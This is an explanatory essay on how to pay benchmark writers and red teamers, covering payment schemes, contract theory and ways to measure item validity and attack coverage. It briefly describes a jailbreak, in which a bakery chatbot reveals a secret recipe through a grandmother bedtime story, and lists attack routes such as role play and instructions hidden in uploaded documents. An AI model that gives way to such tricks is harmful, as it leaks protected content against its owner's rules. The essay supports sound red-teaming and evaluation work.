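# How to pay expert evaluation writers and red teamers

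## What is being bought, and the ways to pay for it

Companies that build AI models, and the researchers who test those models, depend on paid outsiders. *Evaluation writers* produce exam questions and practical tasks. *Red teamers* attack a model on its owner's behalf, trying to trick it or talk it past its safety rules, so that the owner learns of its weaknesses before others do. Many of these people are specialists with other well-paid work, so the buyer has to decide what to offer them and for what, and that choice has a large effect on the work they submit.

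### What the experts hand in

An *item* is a single paid contribution of any kind. The most familiar item is a test question for a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask that each question have a known answer that is unambiguous, easy to verify and hard to find with a quick internet search. A toy example, far too easy for real use, is "How many different necklaces can be made from four beads, each red or blue, if rotations of the same necklace count as one?" The answer is six, and a computer can mark the reply.

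Benchmarks also contain tasks for *agents*, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A writer might supply a library's lending program that charges the wrong fine in leap years, an instruction to repair it, and tests that the repaired program must pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), such tasks are harder to get right than exam questions because the writer must build a working environment and somebody must devise a way to check output that has no fixed form.

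An *adversarial example* is an input written so that a particular model gets it wrong. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform where people wrote sentences that a model would misclassify but another person would not. Other people then checked the results. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. A suitable sentence would be "I'd happily stay here again if every other hotel in town burned down", because a person sees the complaint, while a weak model may count "happily" and "again" as praise.

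A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. For example, a bakery's chatbot that has been told to keep the bread recipe secret might reveal it when a customer asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother reads the recipe aloud. A *universal* jailbreak works across many requests. The buyer pays for a report on the attack. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the report usually contains the prompts with the model's outputs, the category of the problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level.

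The buyers include developers such as OpenAI, which has brought in outside red teamers since 2022, and non-profit groups that build their own tests. Buyers often work with experts through specialist firms.

One reason to bring in outside experts is that the work is difficult. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2024 call for entries from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reported that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models of the day, and urged writers to have five years in a technical job or to be at doctoral level. Judging a model's answer can take as much knowledge as writing the question. OpenAI, for example, needed scientists to assess how well its o1 models could draw up biological experiments. Outside red teamers also caught the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o imitating the user's own voice. Ahmad and colleagues add that a developer's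 verdict on its own product carries more weight when people without a stake in the product have helped test it.

### Validity, coverage, difficulty and volume

An item is *valid* if its answer key or success test is right and it measures what the buyer wants to measure. For agent tasks, Zhu and colleagues split validity into two parts. *Outcome validity* means that passing the check indicates success. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Their example of a failure is τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned nothing also passed these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws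 in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

*Difficulty* can mean how often current models fail an item, or how long a qualified person needs to solve it. The first can be misleading, but it is easy to measure because the buyer only has to run some models.

Suppose a chemist writes a question asking for the pH of hydrochloric acid at 10⁻⁸ moles per litre in pure water at 25 °C. The answer key gives 8.0, which comes from the school formula (minus the logarithm of the acid's concentration). But a pH of 8 is alkaline, and adding acid to water cannot make it alkaline. At this dilution the water contributes more hydrogen ions than the acid does, and a calculation that counts both gives 6.98. Capable models answer 6.98, and the marking program scores them all wrong. Judged by failure rate, the item is as difficult as possible, but it is worthless because models that are better at chemistry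 are more likely to fail it. Correcting the key makes the item valid, but the models then get it right, so a buyer who accepts only questions that models fail rejects it.

An item with a correct answer key can still measure the wrong thing. If the marking program accepts only the string "6.98", a model that replies "about 6.98" fails, and the item tests whether the model follows a format it was never told to use. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

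Screening questions against models therefore increases the proportion with wrong answer keys. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 submissions have wrong keys, and a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. It misses 95 sound questions and, barring luck, all 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions rise from 5% of the submissions to about a third of the 145 questions that remain. The proportion grows with a stronger model, to more than four fifths if the model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly. This effect doesn't require unusual conditions, and it is a good reason to have people review the questions after screening, as Humanity's Last Exam did in two rounds.

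*Coverage* is the share of the relevant topics or kinds of failure that a set of items reaches. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and how the builder draws that sample matters. They give the example of an exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how it handles large numbers, where language models struggle. Each question may be sound, so checking items one at a time will not reveal what the set leaves out.

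Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a sense of how large such gaps can be. It matches 29 benchmarks against a standard catalogue of American occupations and finds that they cover 924 of the catalogue's 18,797 job tasks, about 5%. The benchmarks have some coverage of 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor recruits experts for AI companies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and it lowered the count by leaving out benchmarks that models have already mastered. These caveats seem unlikely to fully explain why coverage is so uneven across fields.

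*Volume* is the number of accepted items. More items make a score more precise. If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 with 400. But more items don't correct faults that the items share. If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, a flawless model scores about 90% whether there are 100 questions or 100,000. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend better sampling, which can let a small set support firmer conclusions than a large one, at lower cost.

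### Five ways to pay

*Per-item pay* is a fixed sum for each accepted item, with or without a bonus. One advertisement on OpenTrain AI's site offered $74 to $127 per accepted expert question, depending on the field. *Tiered pay* is a rate per item that rises with its assessed difficulty or severity. METR, a group that tests agents for dangerous abilities, used to pay $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task. A *prize pool* is a fixed sum that the organiser shares among the best-ranked entries after a deadline, such as the $500,000 for Humanity's Last Exam.

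A *bounty* is a reward that a buyer offers to many people but pays only for a result that meets stated terms. OpenAI (2026) offers approved applicants $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards. The usual arrangement is *hourly or salaried pay*. Fortune (2026) found listings at Mercor from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor claims an average of $86.

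| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who bears the risk of fruitless work | What the buyer must be able to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per item | The buyer accepts the item | The writer, for each rejected item | That the item meets the acceptance rule |
| Tiered | The buyer accepts the item and assigns it a level | The writer, who also risks a low grading | The acceptance rule, plus difficulty or severity on a scale that writers can predict |
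| Prize pool | A high rank after the deadline | Entrants who win nothing; the organiser too, if the whole field is poor | The relative merit of all entries |
| Bounty | A result that meets the posted terms | Searchers who find nothing, or find it second | That the result is real, within the terms and new |
| Hourly or salaried | Time worked | The buyer | The hours, and whether the person uses them well |

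Paying only for accepted questions lowers a writer's average hourly pay. Say a question takes four hours to write, pays $100 on acceptance and has an even chance of being accepted. The writer then earns $12.50 an hour on average, half the $25 they would earn if every question were accepted, and specialists can work this out. Kiela and colleagues point to an earlier project in which people needed more time to produce each valid adversarial example as the target model got stronger. A rate that was fair a year ago may therefore be too low for work against a newer model.

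Work that finds nothing can still be useful to the buyer, which is a problem for most of these payment schemes. If a skilled red teamer spends a month on a safeguard and cannot break it, the owner has some evidence that the safeguard is strong. Hourly or salaried pay covers that month, but a bounty pays nothing for it, and the owner may never hear about the attempt.

The fourth column rules out some arrangements. A buyer who cannot tell a right answer key from a wrong one should not pay per item, because the acceptance rule will let through whatever looks right. Hourly pay does not remove this problem, but it gives writers less reason to exploit it and gives the buyer a chance to train them. The Dynabench team took this approach for a task that involved writing posts to fool a hate speech detector. It judged the subject too complex for crowd workers and hired analysts, who received training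 and feedback throughout.

### Hidden effort and self-selection

Suppose two writers submit questions that look equally good, but only one of them spent an extra hour deriving the answer a second way. The buyer cannot tell which one did. Economists call this hidden effort, and it is the starting point of contract theory, the field for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics.

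The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains the resulting tension in terms of insurance. A fixed salary insures the worker against bad luck, which the employer can usually bear more easily. But full insurance makes people careless, so an employer who cannot watch the work may want to tie pay to results. Results also depend on luck, though, and the more they do, the less they show about effort and the more the theory favours a fixed salary.

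The theory implies that red teamers should be on salary, because finding jailbreaks depends heavily on luck. Yet bounties for jailbreaks exist, probably because the theory concerns an employer who wants steady effort from a particular person. Someone who posts a bounty may not care how hard any one searcher tries, as long as somebody finds a jailbreak. A buyer who wants particular areas searched thoroughly is more like the employer in the theory.

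Pay also affects who takes the work. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, separates two effects of moving from hourly wages to pay per piece. Each worker has a reason to produce more, and the most productive people have a reason to join and stay. Under an hourly wage with a minimum standard, a fast worker earns no more than a slow one who just meets the standard. Lazear does not conclude that pay per piece is always better, since firms that keep hourly wages may save on monitoring and perhaps get higher quality.

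Dohmen and Falk (2006), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, observed this *self-selection* in a laboratory. They first measured their subjects' productivity, then let them choose between a fixed payment and a variable one. Depending on the group, the variable option was a rate per piece, a tournament or a share of joint revenue. Output was much higher under variable pay, mostly because more productive people chose it. Subjects who disliked risk tended to choose the fixed payment. Overconfidence also influenced the choice, particularly in the tournament, and men were more likely than women to choose variable pay.

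A prize pool is a tournament, and a bounty carries at least as much risk. If experts behave like these subjects, both will attract people who are confident and can afford to lose, but not the careful toxicologist with a steady job who doesn't want to risk working a weekend for nothing. If everyone in a specialism is like that toxicologist, the set will lack its topics, even if every entry is valid. Fixed pay attracts these experts, but also some applicants who would have earned little under any other scheme, so the buyer has to screen applicants before hiring.

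"More productive" also depends on how output is measured. The experimenters could measure it directly in the laboratory. A buyer of test questions measures whatever the payment rule counts, and attracts people who are good at producing that. If the rule counts only questions that models fail, the most productive writer may be the one who submits the most incorrect answer keys, because a model's correct answers are then marked as failures.

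## Choosing what to measure before setting a price

A pay rule affects both how much work people do and which parts of the job they spend time on. A question writer with a free afternoon can spend it looking for a twist that makes models answer wrongly, or deriving the answer a second time to check the answer key. If the buyer pays extra for the twist and never sees the second derivation, even an honest writer has a good reason to skip the check.

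### Why a bonus for difficulty can lower validity

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of this problem. They begin with a proposal to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills that tests capture and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm. The model gives the conditions under which those critics are right.

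A small version of it fits question writing. Let d be the writer's effort on difficulty (making models fail the item) and v the effort on validity. The two together cost the writer

½(d² + v²) + g·d·v

The squared terms mean that each extra hour is more burdensome than the last. The number g, between 0 and 1 here, measures how far the two kinds of effort compete. When g is positive, time spent on traps makes further time on checking more burdensome. The writer gains b_d for each unit of effort on difficulty and b_v for each unit on validity. The second reward need not be money; it can include professional pride and the fear that a reviewer will reject a faulty item.

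The writer chooses d and v to make b_d·d + b_v·v, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either effort costs exactly what it earns:

b_d = d + g·v

b_v = v + g·d

Substituting d = b_d − g·v into the equation for b_v gives

v = (b_v − g·b_d) / (1 − g²)

The reward for difficulty, b_d, has a minus sign in the formula for effort on validity, so raising it reduces that effort. If g = 0.5, b_d = 1 and the reward for validity, b_v, is 0.75, effort on validity is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If the buyer then raises b_d to 1.5, effort on validity drops to zero and effort on difficulty rises from 0.83 to 1.5. The buyer sees harder questions and may well conclude that the bonus worked. To keep effort on validity at 0.33, the buyer would also have had to raise b_v from 0.75 to 1.

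Buyers often have no way to reward validity. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate to pay for difficulty, which the buyer can measure, in that case. With the cost function above and a writer who doesn't mind risk, the best rate is the value of difficulty to the buyer minus g times the value of validity, as long as the writer still puts some effort into both. If g is 0.5 and a unit of either effort is worth 2 to the buyer, the best rate for difficulty is 1, half of what it is worth. If validity is worth 4 and the other values stay the same, the best rate is zero.

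At g = 1 the cost depends only on total effort, and the writer puts everything into whichever kind pays better. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. A builder with such a bonus would rush the details that the contract cannot specify. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured part is essential, a fixed wage is best even when the builder is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that people do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide it as the client asks, so it does not apply to a question writer who does nothing without a bonus.

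They also suggest splitting the job so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weaker ones. For a benchmark, that could mean paying one expert by results to find questions that models fail, and paying another a flat fee to check the answer keys.

The result depends on g being positive, and it may not be. Some writers find their traps by working through a problem very carefully. A chemist, for example, might notice that water's own hydrogen ions matter in a very dilute acid. For these writers, each kind of effort makes the other easier, so g is negative and a bonus for difficulty also raises validity. The model also assumes that pay rises smoothly with effort. Under a rule that accepts or rejects whole items, pay jumps at the acceptance threshold, so a writer has little reason to do more than meet it.

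Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction in a field experiment in Chinese factories, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*. Workers received a bonus for quantity, and inspectors secretly checked the quality of their output. Workers did trade quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. In the 2013 working paper, Hong and colleagues describe a sharp fall in quality for that group. Workers already on a piece rate showed no fall in quality, and their output rose only a little. An expert on an hourly rate who is offered a new bonus for fooling a model looks more like the flat-rate group. Professors may not respond as factory workers do, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about adding such a bonus to hourly pay.

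However, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, combined theory with laboratory and field experiments and found that a piece rate can produce both more and better output than a fixed wage. They suggest that workers don't know how well the employer can monitor them, and take the piece rate as a sign that the employer monitors well. This presumably works less well once writers have seen a few faulty items go through.

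### Why screening for failure concentrates wrong keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail can leave a buyer with a larger share of wrong answer keys, even if the writers work exactly as before.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, this raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to about a third. The model in that example failed every faulty question, but a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the writer and so matches the wrong key. If models instead fail 98% of the 50 faulty questions and 20% of the 950 sound ones, the buyer keeps 49 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so about 20% of those it keeps have wrong keys.

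The general rule is easier to see in odds. The submissions contain one wrong key for every 19 right ones. Screening multiplies those odds by the models' failure rate on faulty questions divided by their failure rate on sound ones. This ratio is 4.9 here and would be 9.8 for stronger models that fail only 10% of the sound questions. The table applies the rule to other starting points, with models failing 98% of the faulty questions in every case.

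| Wrong keys among submissions | Wrong keys among survivors if models fail 20% of sound questions | If they fail 10% | If they fail 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 34.0% | 50.8% |
| 10% | 35.3% | 52.1% | 68.5% |

Screening for difficulty and lost effort on checking make each other worse. A bonus for difficulty could draw writers away from checking and raise wrong answer keys from 5% to 10% of submissions. If the buyer then keeps only the questions that models fail, and models fail a tenth of the sound ones, more than half of the kept questions will be faulty.

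Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could apply any screen and count the wrong labels among the images that passed. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 28% among images that one ordinary classifier got wrong and 61% among images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of that last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image a builder of hard tests wants. The effect appeared even though a typical classifier got only about half of the mislabelled images wrong, far fewer than the 98% assumed in the example above.

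The effect also appears in language questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter four collections of them. Stronger filters left harder questions, but they over-selected examples on which human annotators disagreed. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter, which is a problem for a buyer who wants a benchmark to rank models. Marking faults accumulate in the same way as wrong answer keys. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced 308 errors in six benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and attributed only 19 to the models.

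Guo also found two published sets without this enrichment. About 10% of labels were wrong in the released version of ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers had mislabeled, which is no more than in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%). In both projects, people had reviewed the items that models got wrong and removed bad ones. Guo proposed this as the explanation for AdVQA only after seeing the result, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

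The questions that every model fails are therefore useful to check first. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took this approach with a set of statistics exams and manually reviewed each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review confirmed that two had wrong answer keys. The rest were hard, or needed a picture or an earlier question that the models did not have. A buyer who pays the difficulty bonus before such a review will also pay it for questions with wrong keys.

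### Measuring validity

The most direct check is *blind solving*, in which the buyer gives each question in a random sample, without its key, to subject experts who did not write it. The sample should come from the items that survived screening, since their error rate can be several times higher than the rate among all submissions. The sample also needs to be reasonably large. If 10 keys in a sample of 100 are wrong, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

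Hiding the answer key matters because a reader who sees a plausible key can easily follow the writer's reasoning. A chemist who sees "pH 8.0" next to the school formula may approve it without asking where the hydrogen ions come from, which they would have to ask if they solved the problem from scratch.

When a solver disagrees with the answer key, the solver may be the one who is wrong, especially if the question is hard. Suppose experts solve 70% of sound questions, and 5% of keys are wrong. A single expert will then disagree with the key on about 33 questions in 100, of which only 5 have wrong keys. If two experts independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, that is much stronger evidence that the key is wrong. For the remaining disagreements, someone has to compare the expert's derivation with the key's and find the step where they differ.

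Blind solving also turns up ambiguous questions, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats separately from wrong answer keys and grading faults. Two good solvers may read such a question differently and both be right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found items where the answer depended on a convention the question didn't specify. It helps to have solvers write down any assumptions they needed. To find grading faults, the buyer instead feeds the marking program correct answers in several forms, such as "4" and "4.00", and checks whether it accepts them all.

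Many buyers ask reviewers for a verdict, valid or invalid, instead of a full solution. This is cheaper, but it makes raw agreement between reviewers easy to misread. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 items valid and give the same verdict on 88. Two people who each called 90% of items valid at random would agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives 6/18, or 0.33. The reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 16 items that at least one of them called invalid. Agreement on a worked answer such as 6.98 is far more informative, because two people are very unlikely to arrive at the same number by chance.

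Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of reviewers, even when some skip items. *PADMÉ* (2026) shows why it is useful to ask reviewers how sure they are. Three annotators judged 150 pairs, and alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Low agreement may mean that the items are bad or that the reviewers were guessing, and a confidence rating helps to show which.

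Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, because those with the same training can share a mistake. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in a well-known set of programming tasks before its release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still reports material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed. Reviewers also differ in strictness. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers who formed their own view before seeing an automated analysis judged 34.1% of another set broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% broken.

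A buyer can measure how much reviewers miss by mixing in items it already knows to be right or wrong. Guo did this with an annotator who relabelled images from the less studied parts of a hard image benchmark. The annotator found wrong labels on 41% of the images but missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels that Guo had planted. At that catch rate, the 41% implies a true rate of about 57% (0.41 ÷ (10/14)). With only 14 planted errors the range is wide, from 40% to 90%, so a buyer who wants a usable correction would need to plant more.

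Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose the known items. These items should have answers that are beyond reasonable doubt, and they should look like all the others, so that annotators cannot be careful only on the test items. In the scheme they analyse, an annotator receives a base payment plus a bonus for passing the test. This is one way to raise b_v, the reward for validity, when the buyer cannot check every item.

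### Measuring coverage

Measuring coverage requires a list of what could be covered, usually laid out as a grid. For an airline's booking assistant, the rows could be harms: revealing another passenger's details, granting a refund it shouldn't, inventing a policy, and giving unsafe advice about packing batteries. The columns could be ways of attacking it: a direct request, role play, instructions hidden in an uploaded document, and repeated pressure over a long conversation. That makes 16 cells. If 100 jailbreak reports fall into 5 of them, coverage is 5/16, or 31%.

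Two sets of reports can have the same coverage but be spread very differently across the cells. If 80 of the 100 reports are in one cell and the other four cells have 5 each, the buyer has mostly bought one flaw many times. The *Gini–Simpson index* measures this difference. It is one minus the sum of the squares of each cell's share, which is the chance that two reports drawn at random (with the same report allowed twice) come from different cells. It is 0.35 for the lopsided set and 0.80 for a set with 20 reports in each cell. *ASPIRE* (2026) sorts successful attacks on AI agents by consequence, method and where the attacker hid the instructions. It uses both this index and Shannon entropy, which responds more to rare categories.

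Grid scores depend on how finely the buyer divides the grid. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its attacks reach, so six reports, one in each category, could be enough for full marks. It makes sense to fix the grid before any work arrives, because afterwards the buyer may be tempted to fit it to whatever came in. The buyer can also give more weight to the cells that matter most.

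A grid cannot show how many flaws remain in a cell that somebody has already reached. Buyers can estimate that number with *capture–recapture*, a method from ecology. A biologist catches, tags and releases some fish, then later makes a second catch. The share of tagged fish in the second catch estimates the share of the whole population caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

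Let two red teams attack the same system separately. Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A had therefore found 12 of Team B's 30, or 40%. If that is also its success rate on flaws in general, its 40 finds are 40% of the total, and the total is 100:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws out of an estimated 100, so coverage is about 58% and about 42 flaws remain unfound. The estimate is rough because, with an overlap of only 12, chance alone leaves a range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

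The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true of jailbreaks. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap. The overlap is in the denominator, so the estimate is too low. Suppose the system really has 200 flaws. Team A finds each of the 40 easy ones with probability 0.6, and Team B with probability 0.45. For the 160 hard ones, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.075.

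| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | All flaws (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A finds | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Team B finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Both find | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

On average the teams report the same numbers as in the example, 40, 30 and 12, so the buyer again estimates 100 flaws. But there are 200 flaws, and the teams have found 58 of them, so true coverage is 29%. Estimating easy and hard flaws separately would remove the error, if the buyer could tell which flaws are hard before anyone has found them. Estimating each grid cell separately can partly reduce the error where the overlap within each cell is large enough.

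Teams that share notes also inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If the buyer sends the teams to different parts of the grid, they overlap very little and the estimate is too high. For a fair count, both teams need the same brief and no contact with each other. Someone must also decide in advance when two reports describe the same flaw. If a stricter rule cuts the matches from 12 to 10, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

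This affects how to pay, because the method requires a record of who found each flaw. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the required counts: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. A bounty that pays only the first finder gives others little reason to report a flaw that someone may already have claimed. Programmes still receive some duplicates. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues describe reviewers at Google linking reports that share an underlying problem. A buyer who logs those duplicates, and perhaps pays a small sum for them, keeps evidence of how many flaws remain.

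With many searchers instead of two teams, the buyer can use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao. It divides the square of the number of flaws that exactly one person found by twice the number that exactly two people found. If 60 distinct flaws include 30 found once and 15 found twice, at least 900/30 = 30 more probably remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to changes in prompts. It treats the result as a minimum that covers only what the same way of searching could find, so results from thirty English-speaking freelancers who all try role play would reveal little about attacks in Welsh.

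For ordinary failures, as opposed to attacks, a buyer may care less about how many kinds remain undiscovered than about how often users will meet one. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Ten such kinds in 500 test sessions suggest a 2% chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. A buyer can therefore keep paying for tests until the bound is low enough.

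This kind of assurance takes a lot of labelling. Li and colleagues sorted records of real coding sessions into 538 kinds of failure, and needed 3,045 labelled sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. When a cheap automated judge did most of the labelling and a more reliable source checked a portion, they needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. The method also requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. Red teamers choose attacks they expect to work, so their reports do not meet that condition, and a low bound from ordinary sessions is weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker.

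## Per-item pay and bonuses for fooling a model

Buyers of adversarial examples usually pay crowd workers a base rate for each item they write and a bonus if it fools a model. The writer works on a web page that sends each question to the model. Suppose the page shows a short article saying that a ferry stopped running when a bridge opened in 1931, then ran again for two years after a storm closed the bridge in 1962. The writer asks "What carried people across the river in 1963?" and highlights "ferry" in the text as the answer. The page then shows the model's answer, "bridge". Other workers read the article and confirm that "ferry" is right, so the writer earns the bonus.

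If the model had answered "ferry", the writer could have tried another question. After an hour of this, a writer knows fairly well what the model can do and has a financial reason to stop asking questions it can answer.

Bonuses for fooling a model depend on a program that immediately scores the model's answer, and the program makes mistakes. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe writing 100 questions on the Dynabench platform, where the program counted an answer as right if enough of its words matched the writer's. It marked 10 wrong answers as right, and a writer paid by bonus would lose money on each of these. For example, the correct answer to a question about a film producer's current project was a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the original film.

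### A randomized comparison

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether this procedure produces better training data. They randomly assigned workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to three groups. One group tried to fool a language model called BERT, another tried to fool a slightly better one called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

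Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions, which took two to three minutes, or about $15 an hour. Writers in the two model groups also got $0.15 for each question the model answered wrongly, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay. As Kaushik and colleagues describe it, this bonus depended only on the model's answer, so a writer could also earn it by supplying a wrong answer key. A separate group of workers checked about 20% of the questions. If at least 20% of a writer's checked questions were faulty, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

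The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, one set included those two. Another included two of the five at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and a third included two random questions from the group without a model. The table shows results for RoBERTa, a third language model, after training on each set. The scores are percentages of answers that match the key exactly.

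| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions by writers facing BERT | Trained on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers, also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
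| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them on other tests. The drop was larger for BERT. On nine of 12 test sets from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on questions written without a model than when trained on adversarial ones, and on six of those nine the difference was more than 10 points.

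The middle column matters most for pay. Questions that had fooled BERT, which earned the $0.15 bonus, were usually worse training data than a random sample of the same writers' questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong answer keys could also be part of the reason, since selecting questions the model got wrong raises the share with wrong keys, and the validators saw only a fifth of the questions.

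Trying to fool a model also changed what the questions covered. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 questions began with "when" in the set written without a model, 103 in a random sample from writers facing BERT, and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. The drop from 148 to 103 therefore comes from the writers' own choices, and the further drop to 50 from selecting the questions that succeeded. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers asked about them less. Some writers also found shortcuts. One asked for the number one digit below the largest number in the passage, against explicit instructions.

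*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reported a better result for adversarial data on the same 12 test sets. A model trained on 2,000 adversarial questions averaged 58.8 on a measure that gives partial credit, against 52.0 after training on 2,000 ordinary ones. In this study three validators checked every question, and writers got the bonus only if the validators confirmed that the question had fooled the model. This validation might explain the better result, but the study also used a stronger target model, different passages and far smaller training sets than the earlier one. In both studies, the writers who had a bonus could also see a model, while the comparison group had neither, so the results don't isolate the effect of the money.

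### Bowman and Dahl's objection, and many-round collection

The missing "when" questions illustrate a broader objection. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. If the target model already has a skill that the task requires, this method can leave that skill out of the benchmark, and a later model could lose it without the benchmark showing the loss.

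Selecting questions that one model fails can also make another model look better when it is only different. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, and their failures are unrelated, so they share about 10. A would score 0% and B about 90% on a benchmark made of the 100 questions that A failed, although the two models are equally good. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers could climb a leaderboard by building models that make unusual mistakes.

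They would prefer ordinary test sets with more careful labels and more questions or harder ones. This can be expensive, because a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They would still allow adversarial writing as an occasional competition, in which organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models.

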